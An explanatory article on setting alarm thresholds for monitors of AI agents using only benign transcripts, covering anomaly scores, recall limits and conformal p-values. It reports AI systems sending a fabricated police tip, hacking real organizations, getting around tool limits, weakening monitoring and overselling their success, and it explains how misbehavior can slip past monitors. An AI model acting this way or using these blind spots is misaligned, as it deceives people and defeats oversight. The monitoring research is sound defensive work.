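# Calibrating alarms for AI misbehavior using only examples of benign behavior

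## The problem of setting an alarm without examples of misbehavior

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, running code and filling in forms. A monitor is a second program that checks this work and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Most monitors give each piece of work a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The people who run an agent (its overseers) could choose a threshold that would have caught past misbehavior, but they usually have few or no records of the misbehavior they fear most. They do have thousands or millions of records of ordinary work, and they can set the threshold from those alone. This gives them firm control over how often the alarm goes off on ordinary work, but not over how much misbehavior it misses.

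A case from 2026 illustrates what overseers would otherwise have to foresee. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder without being asked. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" in a test when it landed on a police page with a tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention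 forms.

The fake murder tip that Claude sent to police went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. By the police department's account, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the department on October 7 (a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8). That report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts the company's recent cases into four categories. One is exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which most security engineers would have listed as something to watch for. Another is using link-shortening services to get around a limit in the model's own web-fetching tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays press reports that the agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. It is hard to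 imagine a developer listing all of these behaviors in advance.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A transcript is the record of one piece of work by an agent, including its messages, its tool calls (the commands it uses to operate other software) and any visible reasoning. A monitor computes a score S(x) for a transcript x, and the alarm goes off if S(x) is greater than a threshold t. The score might be a classifier's estimate of the probability that the transcript is unsafe, or an anomaly score, which is higher when the transcript is less like the benign ones. The threshold works the same way for both.

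Suppose an agent produces 10,010 transcripts, and in ten of them it misbehaves. A monitor might do this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign transcripts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Misbehaving transcripts | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that set off the alarm, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of misbehaving transcripts that set off the alarm, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Each rate uses only its own row of the table, so neither depends on how common misbehavior is. (The reviewer's day does depend on it: 106 alarms arrive, and 100 of them are nothing.)

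The false-alarm rate and recall both fall or stay the same as the threshold t rises. Neither rate means much without the other. A monitor that flags 1% of transcripts at random has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 1%, so a monitor is useful only to the extent that its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate.

### Why the bottom row is usually empty

Serious misbehavior has been rare so far. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found Claude models breaking into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. In August, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a first pass flagged 9.2 million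 transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions told them they were in a simulation. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are a poor guide to what a different failure would look like.

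Milder misbehavior is easier to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research lab Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions (roughly 95) contained severe monitor evasion, meaning that the agent weakened a review or monitoring process without permission, and 1.8% (roughly 86) contained severe overselling of the agent's own success. Those are enough examples for some calibration. In Transluce's own traffic of about 3,600 sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. An overseer can therefore have many examples or almost none, depending on whose agents they are watching. Zhang also chose the two behaviors after reading individual sessions, so both had already happened where someone could see them.

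There may be no examples of the worst kinds of misbehavior an overseer wants to detect. A company that worries its agent might sabotage its backups needs to tune the alarm before the first sabotage happens.

Developers can produce examples of misbehavior by putting an agent in a simulated situation that invites it and keeping the transcripts in which the agent gives in. But agents behave differently in staged situations than in real ones. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect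 descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. Some staged misbehavior may therefore come from a model guessing the purpose wrongly, and an alarm tuned on it would be tuned partly to that confusion.

Newer models may make this worse. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected the model's internal awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went, or how far. Without that estimate, nobody can adjust the staged transcripts to resemble real ones.

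### Three ways to choose the threshold

An overseer who has real, labelled misbehavior can aim at recall directly. They score the known cases, set the threshold t low enough that, say, 90% of them set off the alarm, and then use benign transcripts to measure the false alarm rate. The resulting recall figure is a fair estimate for misbehavior of the same kind. By the time it published its October report, Anthropic had built tooling that blocked every case described there when tested. It had also switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Testing on known cases is worthwhile, but how well the results predict detection of the next incident depends on how closely it resembles those cases, which the cases themselves can't show.

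Generating synthetic misbehavior solves the shortage of examples. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, needed safe and unsafe conversations to train a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. They took prompts from an existing dataset, had a language model answer them with a set level of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each answer actually was. This produced 85,164 training conversations. Simulations with agents take more work, but developers run them too. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran them on models from six companies, focusing on four failure modes. Both projects had to choose in advance what kinds of bad behavior to produce. A threshold set using such examples depends on that choice, as well as on how closely staged behavior resembles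 real behavior.

With benign transcripts only, the overseer gives up on aiming at recall and aims at the false-alarm rate. They set aside some benign transcripts that played no part in building the score. These are the calibration set. They score them all and put t where only a tolerable share lies above it. With 1,000 calibration transcripts and a tolerance of 1%, t goes between the tenth-highest and the eleventh-highest score. Feng and colleagues use the same rule to compare monitors. They choose t so that

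P(S(x) > t) = α, for x drawn from the safe conversations,

with α = 0.01 and 2,160 safe conversations to measure it on, so that about 22 of them lie above the threshold. No unsafe conversation enters into this step, even though their guard model learned its score from labelled unsafe ones. The score and the threshold are separate choices, and an overseer can make the second from benign data whatever went into the first. Whether new benign transcripts will set off the alarm at the same 1% depends on their being exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that nothing about the work has changed in between.

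Calibration also depends on the calibration set being benign. An overseer at Anthropic collecting "normal" transcripts in August 2026 could easily have included the false murder tip, since nobody had noticed it yet. If such a transcript has a high score, it raises the threshold, and similar transcripts become more likely to get through. One misbehaving transcript in 1,000 shifts the threshold by at most one rank. Misbehavior that recurs throughout the calibration set is worse, because the alarm then treats it as normal.

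Engineers were setting limits from normal operation long before AI agents existed. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, sketched the first control chart in 1924. It plotted measurements from a production line against limits computed from the line's past output, so an engineer could notice trouble without a list of every possible fault. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s. Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model built statistical profiles of each user's normal activity and treated departures from them as possible break-ins. Machine-learning researchers call the problem one-class classification because the training data contain only one class. The best-known method, the one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced around 2000, draws a boundary around most of the training data, and the user sets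 in advance the maximum fraction that may fall outside. Security teams now want similar profiles for AI agents but are finding them difficult to establish. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a survey by the security company Abnormal AI in which nearly half of respondents called their organizations not at all effective at establishing what normal agent behavior is, though about two in five called them very or extremely effective.

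### Benign transcripts fix one rate and leave the other open

A sample of benign transcripts is enough to estimate an alarm's false-alarm rate, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. But the calibration set can't provide an estimate of recall, the share of misbehaving transcripts that the alarm catches, because it contains no misbehaving transcripts.

The overseer cannot estimate an alarm's recall from benign transcripts alone. Take any score and any threshold, as long as some possible transcripts score above the threshold and some below. Recall is 0% if this particular agent's misbehavior always scores below the threshold, and 100% if it always scores above. The calibration set is identical in the two cases, so the overseer cannot use it to work out which case they are in. Going from a thousand benign transcripts to a million would make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise,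 but recall could still be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall, so the overseer can always accept more false alarms in the hope of catching more misbehavior, but they can't find out from benign data how much more they are catching, if any.

Detection rates also vary widely in practice. With its threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations, a guard model trained by Feng and colleagues caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had seen in training. At the same threshold, it caught 0.6% of conversations in which the assistant deceived the user about a missing or failed tool, and none of the 1,998 in which the assistant wrote insecure code. Both rates are below the false-alarm rate. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would have caught about 20 of the 1,998.

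Besides benign data, an overseer needs some reason to believe that misbehavior gets high scores. For an anomaly score, the usual reason is that misbehavior should look unusual. This is plausible for an agent that suddenly starts probing a server, but less clear for the Philadelphia tip. The model's assignment was to carry out example tasks on random web pages, so a few bland sentences typed into a form may have looked much like the rest of its work. Anthropic's own interpretation is that the model was only producing example content. The form was different because it belonged to a murder investigation. A score based on the subject of the page might have ranked the transcript near the top, while one based on the sequence of tool calls might have ranked it near the middle. The overseer could have calibrated either score to a 1% false-alarm rate, but could not have used the benign transcripts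 to tell which score to choose.

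## Scores that measure how unusual a transcript is, and their limits

Overseers use anomaly scores in the hope that harmful work will look unusual, and sometimes it does. But unusual, suspicious-looking and harmful are three different properties that are easy to confuse. A transcript is unusual if few benign transcripts resemble it. It is suspicious-looking if it would worry a human reader. It is harmful if the work it records does damage or breaks the overseer's rules, whether or not anyone notices.

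| Example | Unusual | Suspicious-looking | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user writes in Swahili to an agent whose users have always written in English | Yes | No | No |
| A security team asks an agent, for the first time, to break into the company's own test server | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent reads a file of passwords every night because its job is to replace old ones | No | Yes | No |
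| An agent that fixes hundreds of small bugs a day slips a security hole into one fix | No | No | Yes |
| Agents on a project routinely switch off failing tests, and one does it again | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that should be tidying a spreadsheet starts scanning the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A score that perfectly measured how unusual a transcript is would flag the Swahili conversation and the authorized break-in but miss the security hole and the switched-off test. Scoring how suspicious a transcript looks would avoid flagging the Swahili conversation, but even a perfect score of this kind would flag the nightly password job and miss the security hole.

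The Swahili case comes from an experiment in which Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. Their guard model alone flagged none of them. When they combined it with a score based on Mahalanobis distance (explained below), the monitor flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the benign data reduced this to 7.6%. An overseer can therefore remove most of these false alarms with a few added examples, but only after someone has read the flagged conversations and found them harmless.

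In a different setting, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether a monitor for unusual behavior could tell harmful changes from harmless ones. They had AI agents write programs that play arcade games or manage a simulated online service, then changed the environment the programs ran in. Some changes broke a program, meaning it kept less than half of its former score, while others left it working. A monitor that had learned the normal range of various statistics from 20 ordinary runs missed 5% of the failures in the game Seaquest and none in the online service. But when the environment had changed and the program still worked, the monitor also went off in 69% of cases in Seaquest and 52% in the online service. On runs with no change, it went off at most 3% of the time. The study looked at failures rather than misbehavior, but a monitor for misbehavior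 can likewise detect change reliably without being able to tell whether the change matters.

### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the text that actually followed. For a transcript x with tokens x₁, …, xₙ,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

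A transcript's perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to its tokens. If every token had probability 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

A general language model's perplexity would mostly reflect how unusual the text is compared with that model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in safe conversations, then measured its perplexity on new conversations. Text unlike the safe conversations should be harder for this model to predict, and so have higher perplexity.

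Perplexity averages over every token, so a few very unlikely tokens barely change it in a long transcript. If a transcript has 2,000 tokens, each with probability 1/4, its perplexity is 4.00. Replacing ten of them with tokens to which the model assigned a probability of one in a million, which might be a command that deletes the backups, raises the perplexity to only 4.26. A harmless transcript whose tokens all had probability 0.23, perhaps because the user writes a little oddly, has a perplexity of 4.35 and so ranks as more unusual. In a transcript of 50 tokens, the same ten replacements would have raised the perplexity to 48.

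Feng and colleagues saw this effect when they looked at perplexity token by token. Average perplexity works well on sycophantic answers, where flattering language runs through the whole response. When an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are surprising, so they raise the average only slightly. An overseer could instead score each transcript by its most surprising stretch of 20 tokens. But agents' transcripts are full of random-looking file names, keys and error codes, so the most surprising stretch of a harmless transcript is often very surprising too.

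### Mahalanobis distance on internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Two transcripts with quite different wording can produce similar activations if the model treats them as similar, so an overseer might measure strangeness there instead. They run many benign transcripts through a model, record the activation vector h at a chosen layer, and compute the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new transcript is

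D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more if benign transcripts rarely deviate in that direction.

Here is an example with two activations. Suppose the first is high when the agent deletes files and the second is high when the user has asked for files to go. (Real activations rarely have such tidy meanings, and there are thousands of them.) Both average 0 with variance 1 across benign transcripts. Their correlation is 0.8, because agents mostly delete files when someone has asked. Then

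Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and D² = (h₁² − 1.6 h₁h₂ + h₂²) / 0.36.

An agent that deletes many files on request might have activations (2, 2), which gives D² = 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, so D is about 2.1. An agent that deletes many files without a request might have activations (2, −2), which gives D² = 14.4/0.36 = 40, so D is about 6.3. Both points are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the average, and each activation on its own is equally extreme in the two cases, so the larger D comes from the unusual combination of activations.

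Estimating Σ for thousands of activations takes many benign transcripts, and with too few, Σ has no inverse. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026), which uses the same distance to catch tampered inputs to image classifiers, avoids this problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

The distance can only pick up differences that the activations contain. Feng and colleagues computed it from their guard model's activations. When they plotted these activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic conversations also lay near this line, and adding Mahalanobis distance improved detection less for them than for conversations far from the line. Feng and colleagues explain this by saying that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that made no difference in its training data. Two kinds of behavior that an overseer would want to tell apart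 may therefore have similar activations.

### A language model's suspicion rating

An overseer can also use a language model to score a transcript. The overseer gives the model the transcript and a description of the agent's job and rules, then asks for a suspicion rating from 0 to 100, which is used as the score. Computing this score requires no benign transcripts, because the model has already learned something about what wrongdoing looks like from its training.

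A few harmless transcripts with high ratings can push the threshold too high. If an overseer has 1,000 benign transcripts and tolerates 1% false alarms, eleven harmless transcripts rated 95 are enough to raise the threshold to 95, and misbehavior rated 90 goes undetected. Feng and colleagues had this problem when they gave a model a written set of principles and asked it to rate how well each conversation complied, from 0 (extreme violation) to 100. The model occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, so they had to set a strict threshold, and the judge caught less than their trained guard model did. Coarse ratings also limit the choice of threshold. Suppose 3% of benign transcripts are rated exactly 80 and 0.5% are rated higher. The overseer can then have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% or 3.5%, but can only get a rate in between by breaking ties, for example by averaging several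 ratings of each transcript.

It also matters whether a judge is asked to rate how strange a transcript is or how bad the behavior in it is. Cao and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex unlabelled records of its own programs playing Seaquest. Codex concluded that the environment had changed in all 120 failing episodes and in none of the unchanged ones. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing episodes and in only 9% of the episodes with harmless changes, so it could mostly tell the two apart. GLM-5.2 did much worse with less information. It received hourly summaries of the simulated online service and had to decide after each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of the deployments of Codex's programs that later failed, it reported a change before one had happened.

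### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Good and bad outputs can look the same to a reviewer if the work is complicated enough. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to flag outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the outputs themselves look fine. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu. (The center, usually called ARC, does theoretical research on AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

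The post uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In a trusted set of cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. Later, the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because it predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same, but the computation that produced them should be different. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts a visible diamond. On the trusted set, f varies around its average E[f], and an explanation of the model's workings accounts for that variation. For a new input x*, the overseer checks how much of f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for, and the alarm goes off if a lot is left unexplained. Because the alarm depends on how the model produces its output, an ordinary input can set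 it off, and a strange input that the model handles in the normal way may not.

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) presents the method as related to interpretability research, which tries to understand how models work inside, but less demanding. The overseer has to detect that an explanation of the model's behavior has stopped working, but no person has to understand the explanation. Jenner expects some harmless cases to trigger the alarm and hopes that with the right notion of "unusual reasons", all the bad cases will trigger it too.

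A model's reasons for an answer are difficult to measure, so some researchers use Mahalanobis distance as a stand-in. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to internal features from Alice's easy questions and used the distance from it to flag Bob's answers. But a detector could succeed at this by responding only to the unfamiliar name in the prompt, not to the model's reasons for its answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and kept the test names out of the detector's reference data. With their standard detector on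 one of the models, detection improved on only one task and got worse or stayed the same on the others. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a report on earlier experiments, found that more elaborate mechanistic methods did not consistently beat simple ones based on activations.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted examples can account for an output, without using activations. They randomly nudge the model's weights many times, each time recording the model's loss (a measure of its error) on every trusted example and on the test output. If the model relies on the same internal mechanisms for both, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation counts as anomalous. Their main test case is the backdoor, a hidden behavior that researchers plant in a model and that a trigger in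 the input sets off. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to depend on weights that have little effect on normal behavior, because otherwise it would have damaged that behavior and somebody would have noticed. This argument makes sense for a planted backdoor, but it is less clear that it applies to an agent that uses its ordinary planning ability to do something it shouldn't.

A former ARC researcher makes a related objection in the post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A model might behave well during training because good behavior helps it gain power later, then betray its developers when it gets the chance. In one sense it does both for its usual reason. If the overseer defines "usual reason" narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, harmless novelty will also set off the alarm. In the post's example, a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots and the AI system defends the diamond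 with its own swarm. The diamond is still there afterward, but it is hard to say whether it stayed for the usual reason. ARC has proposed separating tampering from harmless novelty by deleting part of the AI system's plan and checking what the cameras would then show. If half the plan were deleted, an honest defense might lose the diamond, while a tampering plan might leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. The researcher doubts this would work if the system hired people to do the tampering.

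Mechanistic anomaly detection remains mostly a hope. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC is instead working on explaining why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director estimates that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

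### A ceiling on recall

However clever the score, an alarm can't separate transcripts that look the same to it. Let P be the distribution of benign transcripts and Q the distribution of misbehaving ones. For any set A of possible transcripts, P(A) is the probability that a benign transcript falls in A, and Q(A) is the same for a misbehaving one. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any set can produce:

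TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When there are finitely many possible transcripts, it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all transcripts x.

Now let A be the set of transcripts that set off some alarm. Its false-alarm rate is α = P(A) and its recall is Q(A). Then

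recall − α = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q),

because TV is the largest such gap over all sets and A is one of them. So recall is at most α + TV(P, Q). That is the whole proof. It applies to every score and every threshold.

For example, suppose a monitor sees only the last tool call in each transcript, with these probabilities:

| Last tool call | Benign (P) | Misbehaving (Q) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
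| Edits a file | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Requests a web page | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Reads a password | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The differences add up to 0.38, so the total variation distance is 0.19. An alarm that uses only this information and has a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore have a recall of at most 20%. An alarm that goes off whenever the agent ends by reading a password has this false-alarm rate and a recall of exactly 20%.

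Cao and colleagues point out that the relevant distance is between benign and failing runs as the monitor records them. If the monitor in the example recorded only whether the last call was a web request, the probability would be 0.30 for both kinds of run, so the distance would be 0 and recall could never exceed the false-alarm rate. When Cao and colleagues had programs compile reports from a suite of simulated apps, their general monitor missed 61% of the failures because the changes affected formats and nested structures that it did not record.

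The ceiling on recall is also lower when most of an agent's misbehavior looks normal. A lemma in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) shows that if only a share γ of the misbehaving transcripts come from a different distribution and the rest look exactly like benign ones, the distance between misbehaving and benign transcripts is multiplied by γ. If only 5% of an agent's sabotage leaves a trace, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate has a recall of at most 6%, even if the trace is unmistakable. Judging transcripts in batches can help. By the same lemma, the distance for N independent transcripts is at most N times the distance for one, so a batch of ten could raise it from 0.05 to at most 0.5.

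The bound is standard in other fields. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to limit how well attacks on private data can work, adds that recall can't exceed 100%, and constructs a case that reaches the bound. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software meant to distinguish students' writing from AI-generated text. Developers of such software can generate as much AI text as they like to study, but an overseer with only benign transcripts has no samples from Q, so they can't estimate the distance or calculate the bound.

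### Benign data can't choose the direction

Even if P and Q are far apart, the overseer still has to choose the right scores to flag. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An alarm that flags scores above 2.33 has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose the scores of misbehaving transcripts are also normally distributed with mean 0, but with standard deviation 0.5. The threshold is then 4.66 standard deviations above their mean, so the alarm catches only about two in a million misbehaving transcripts. Flagging 1% of transcripts at random would catch about 6,000 times as many.

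These misbehaving transcripts look more ordinary than benign ones. An agent that takes care to write bland, typical text might produce them. The total variation distance is about 0.32, so the bound would allow a recall of 33% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best possible recall with this score is only 2%, and the overseer would have to flag the most average transcripts to reach it. This is because a misbehaving transcript is at most twice as likely as a benign one to score close to 0, and less likely to score far from 0.

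The choice can also matter much more. Suppose misbehavior lowers the score by three standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. This could happen if the score is based on perplexity and an agent that is hiding something fills its transcript with predictable repetition. An alarm for scores below −2.33 would catch 75% of the misbehavior, while an alarm for scores above 2.33 would catch about one case in 20 million. Both have a false-alarm rate of 1%, so we can't tell from benign scores alone which is better.

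A more general argument covers every possible kind of misbehavior. If we divide the range of scores into 100 intervals that each hold 1% of the benign scores, we can define an alarm for each interval that goes off only for scores inside it. Each alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Every misbehaving transcript's score falls into exactly one interval, so the recalls of the 100 alarms add up to 100% and average 1%, whatever Q is. An overseer who picked one of these alarms at random would therefore catch, on average, the same share of misbehavior as one who ignored the scores and flagged a random 1% of transcripts. Benign data can't improve the choice, because all 100 alarms have the same false-alarm rate.

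By convention, anomaly scores usually treat high values as unusual, but a very low value can be unusual too. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, because every transcript deviates a little from the average in each of thousands of directions and these deviations add up. A transcript with a distance of 5 would be extremely unusual, yet it would get the lowest score of all. Misbehavior can also get low scores in practice. When Feng and colleagues added perplexity to their guard model, recall on deception about missing or failed tools fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

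Flagging whatever is improbable does not avoid the choice, because how improbable something looks depends on how one describes it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine what happens to probability densities when one expresses the same data in different coordinates. Take the standard normal scores again and replace each one with its percentile among benign scores. This discards no information, since anyone can convert the percentiles back. But benign percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so every value is now equally dense and there are no rare values left to flag. The problem affects scores based on continuous quantities such as activations. (Tokens are discrete and have actual probabilities, so perplexity escapes this particular problem.)

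Choosing a model can mean making the same decision without realizing it. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives an example in which unlabelled data contain several clusters, one of them dense, and some scattered points. The anomalies might be the dense cluster, the scattered points or some of each. A simple model would probably rank the dense cluster as more anomalous, and a more flexible one would pick the scattered points, so choosing between the models involves guessing which points are anomalies.

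### What a well-chosen score adds

Anomaly scores can work because people choose scores that they have reason to expect will be high for misbehavior. Those reasons come from outside the benign data, and they differ from score to score.

| Score | What its user assumes about misbehavior |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | It fills a large share of the transcript with text that a model of benign work predicts badly |
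| Mahalanobis distance | It moves the activations far from the benign average, in directions where benign transcripts vary little |
| A judge's rating | It shows in the transcript, and the judge's training prepared it to recognize that kind of wrongdoing |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The model produces it with internal machinery that played little part in benign work |

An overseer can also monitor many directions at once. Suppose each transcript has 32 independent scores, all standard normal for benign work. An alarm that goes off when any score exceeds 3.42 has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If misbehavior raises one score by four standard deviations, this alarm catches about 72% of it, even if the overseer doesn't know which score to watch. An overseer who knew could monitor that score alone with a threshold of 2.33 and catch 95%. Not knowing the direction therefore lowers the detection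 rate, but the alarm can still catch much of the misbehavior if it is far from normal in at least one of the monitored directions.

Cao and colleagues found much the same when they added randomly chosen statistics to the checks that agents had written for their own Seaquest programs. The checks missed 51% of failures with one added statistic and 4% with 32. The drawback of tracking many statistics is that harmless changes also set off alarms, as happened with the team's general monitor.

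A monitor can raise fewer false alarms if its designers know what failure consists of. Cao and colleagues also tried a rule that triggers an alarm when a program's count of successes, such as rescued divers in Seaquest, falls below half its usual level. It missed 7% of the failures in Seaquest and 8% in the online service, slightly more than the general monitor. But among changes that left the program working, it triggered an alarm in only 11% of cases in Seaquest and in none in the online service, where the general monitor had done so in more than half. The rule works only if the monitor has access to a success count. The reporting task had none, because a program could not observe whether its report was correct. The rule would also miss an agent that plants a security hole while doing its assigned work well, because the agent's success count would stay high.

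## Conformal p-values for a single transcript

A raw anomaly score is hard to interpret. The Mahalanobis distances in Feng and colleagues' experiments mostly lay between 50 and 100, so a conversation at 110 is unusual, but an overseer can't tell from the score alone whether one benign conversation in fifty scores that high or one in fifty thousand. A conformal p-value shows how unusual the score is by replacing it with its rank among the scores of benign transcripts. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques for giving any model's output a guaranteed error rate, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s.

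### Ranking a new transcript

The overseer needs a supply of benign transcripts and an alarm level α, the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the benign transcripts at random into a fitting part and a calibration set of n transcripts.
2. Fit the score on the fitting part alone, then freeze it. For Mahalanobis distance, this means computing the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ.
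3. Score the n calibration transcripts to get S₁, …, Sₙ.
4. Score the new transcript x with the same frozen function and compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores Sᵢ ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1).
5. Raise the alarm if p(x) ≤ α.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Suppose there are n = 99 calibration scores, and the four highest are 9.1, 8.4, 7.7 and 7.5. A new transcript scores 8.0. Two calibration scores are at least that large, so p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. The alarm goes off if α is 5%, but not if α is 1%.

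Papers differ on whether high or low scores indicate outliers. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses low scores for outliers, so its formula counts the calibration scores at or below the new one. Using this formula with a score that is high for strange transcripts would trigger alarms on the most typical ones.

The overseer can also turn the rule into a fixed threshold, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) do for outlier detection in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The alarm goes off when the new score is above the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 calibration transcripts and α = 1%, k is 991, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A simpler rule puts the threshold between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores, so that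 exactly 1% of the calibration set lies above it. The conformal threshold is slightly stricter, and the difference matters more for small calibration sets. With 100 transcripts, the simpler rule puts the threshold between the two highest scores. If it is just above the second-highest, the chance of a false alarm is close to 2 in 101, about twice what the overseer wanted.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on the calibration transcripts and a new benign one being exchangeable. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeability implies that if someone shuffled the new transcript in with the calibration transcripts and removed the dates, nobody could do better than chance at picking it out.

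Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but transcripts don't have to be independent to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that a random sample without replacement from a fixed archive is also exchangeable. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of variables that are each the sum of a separate random part and a random part they all share. Similarly, if the same long-winded model wrote every transcript, all the scores may be higher, but the new transcript's score is no more likely than the others to rank high or low.

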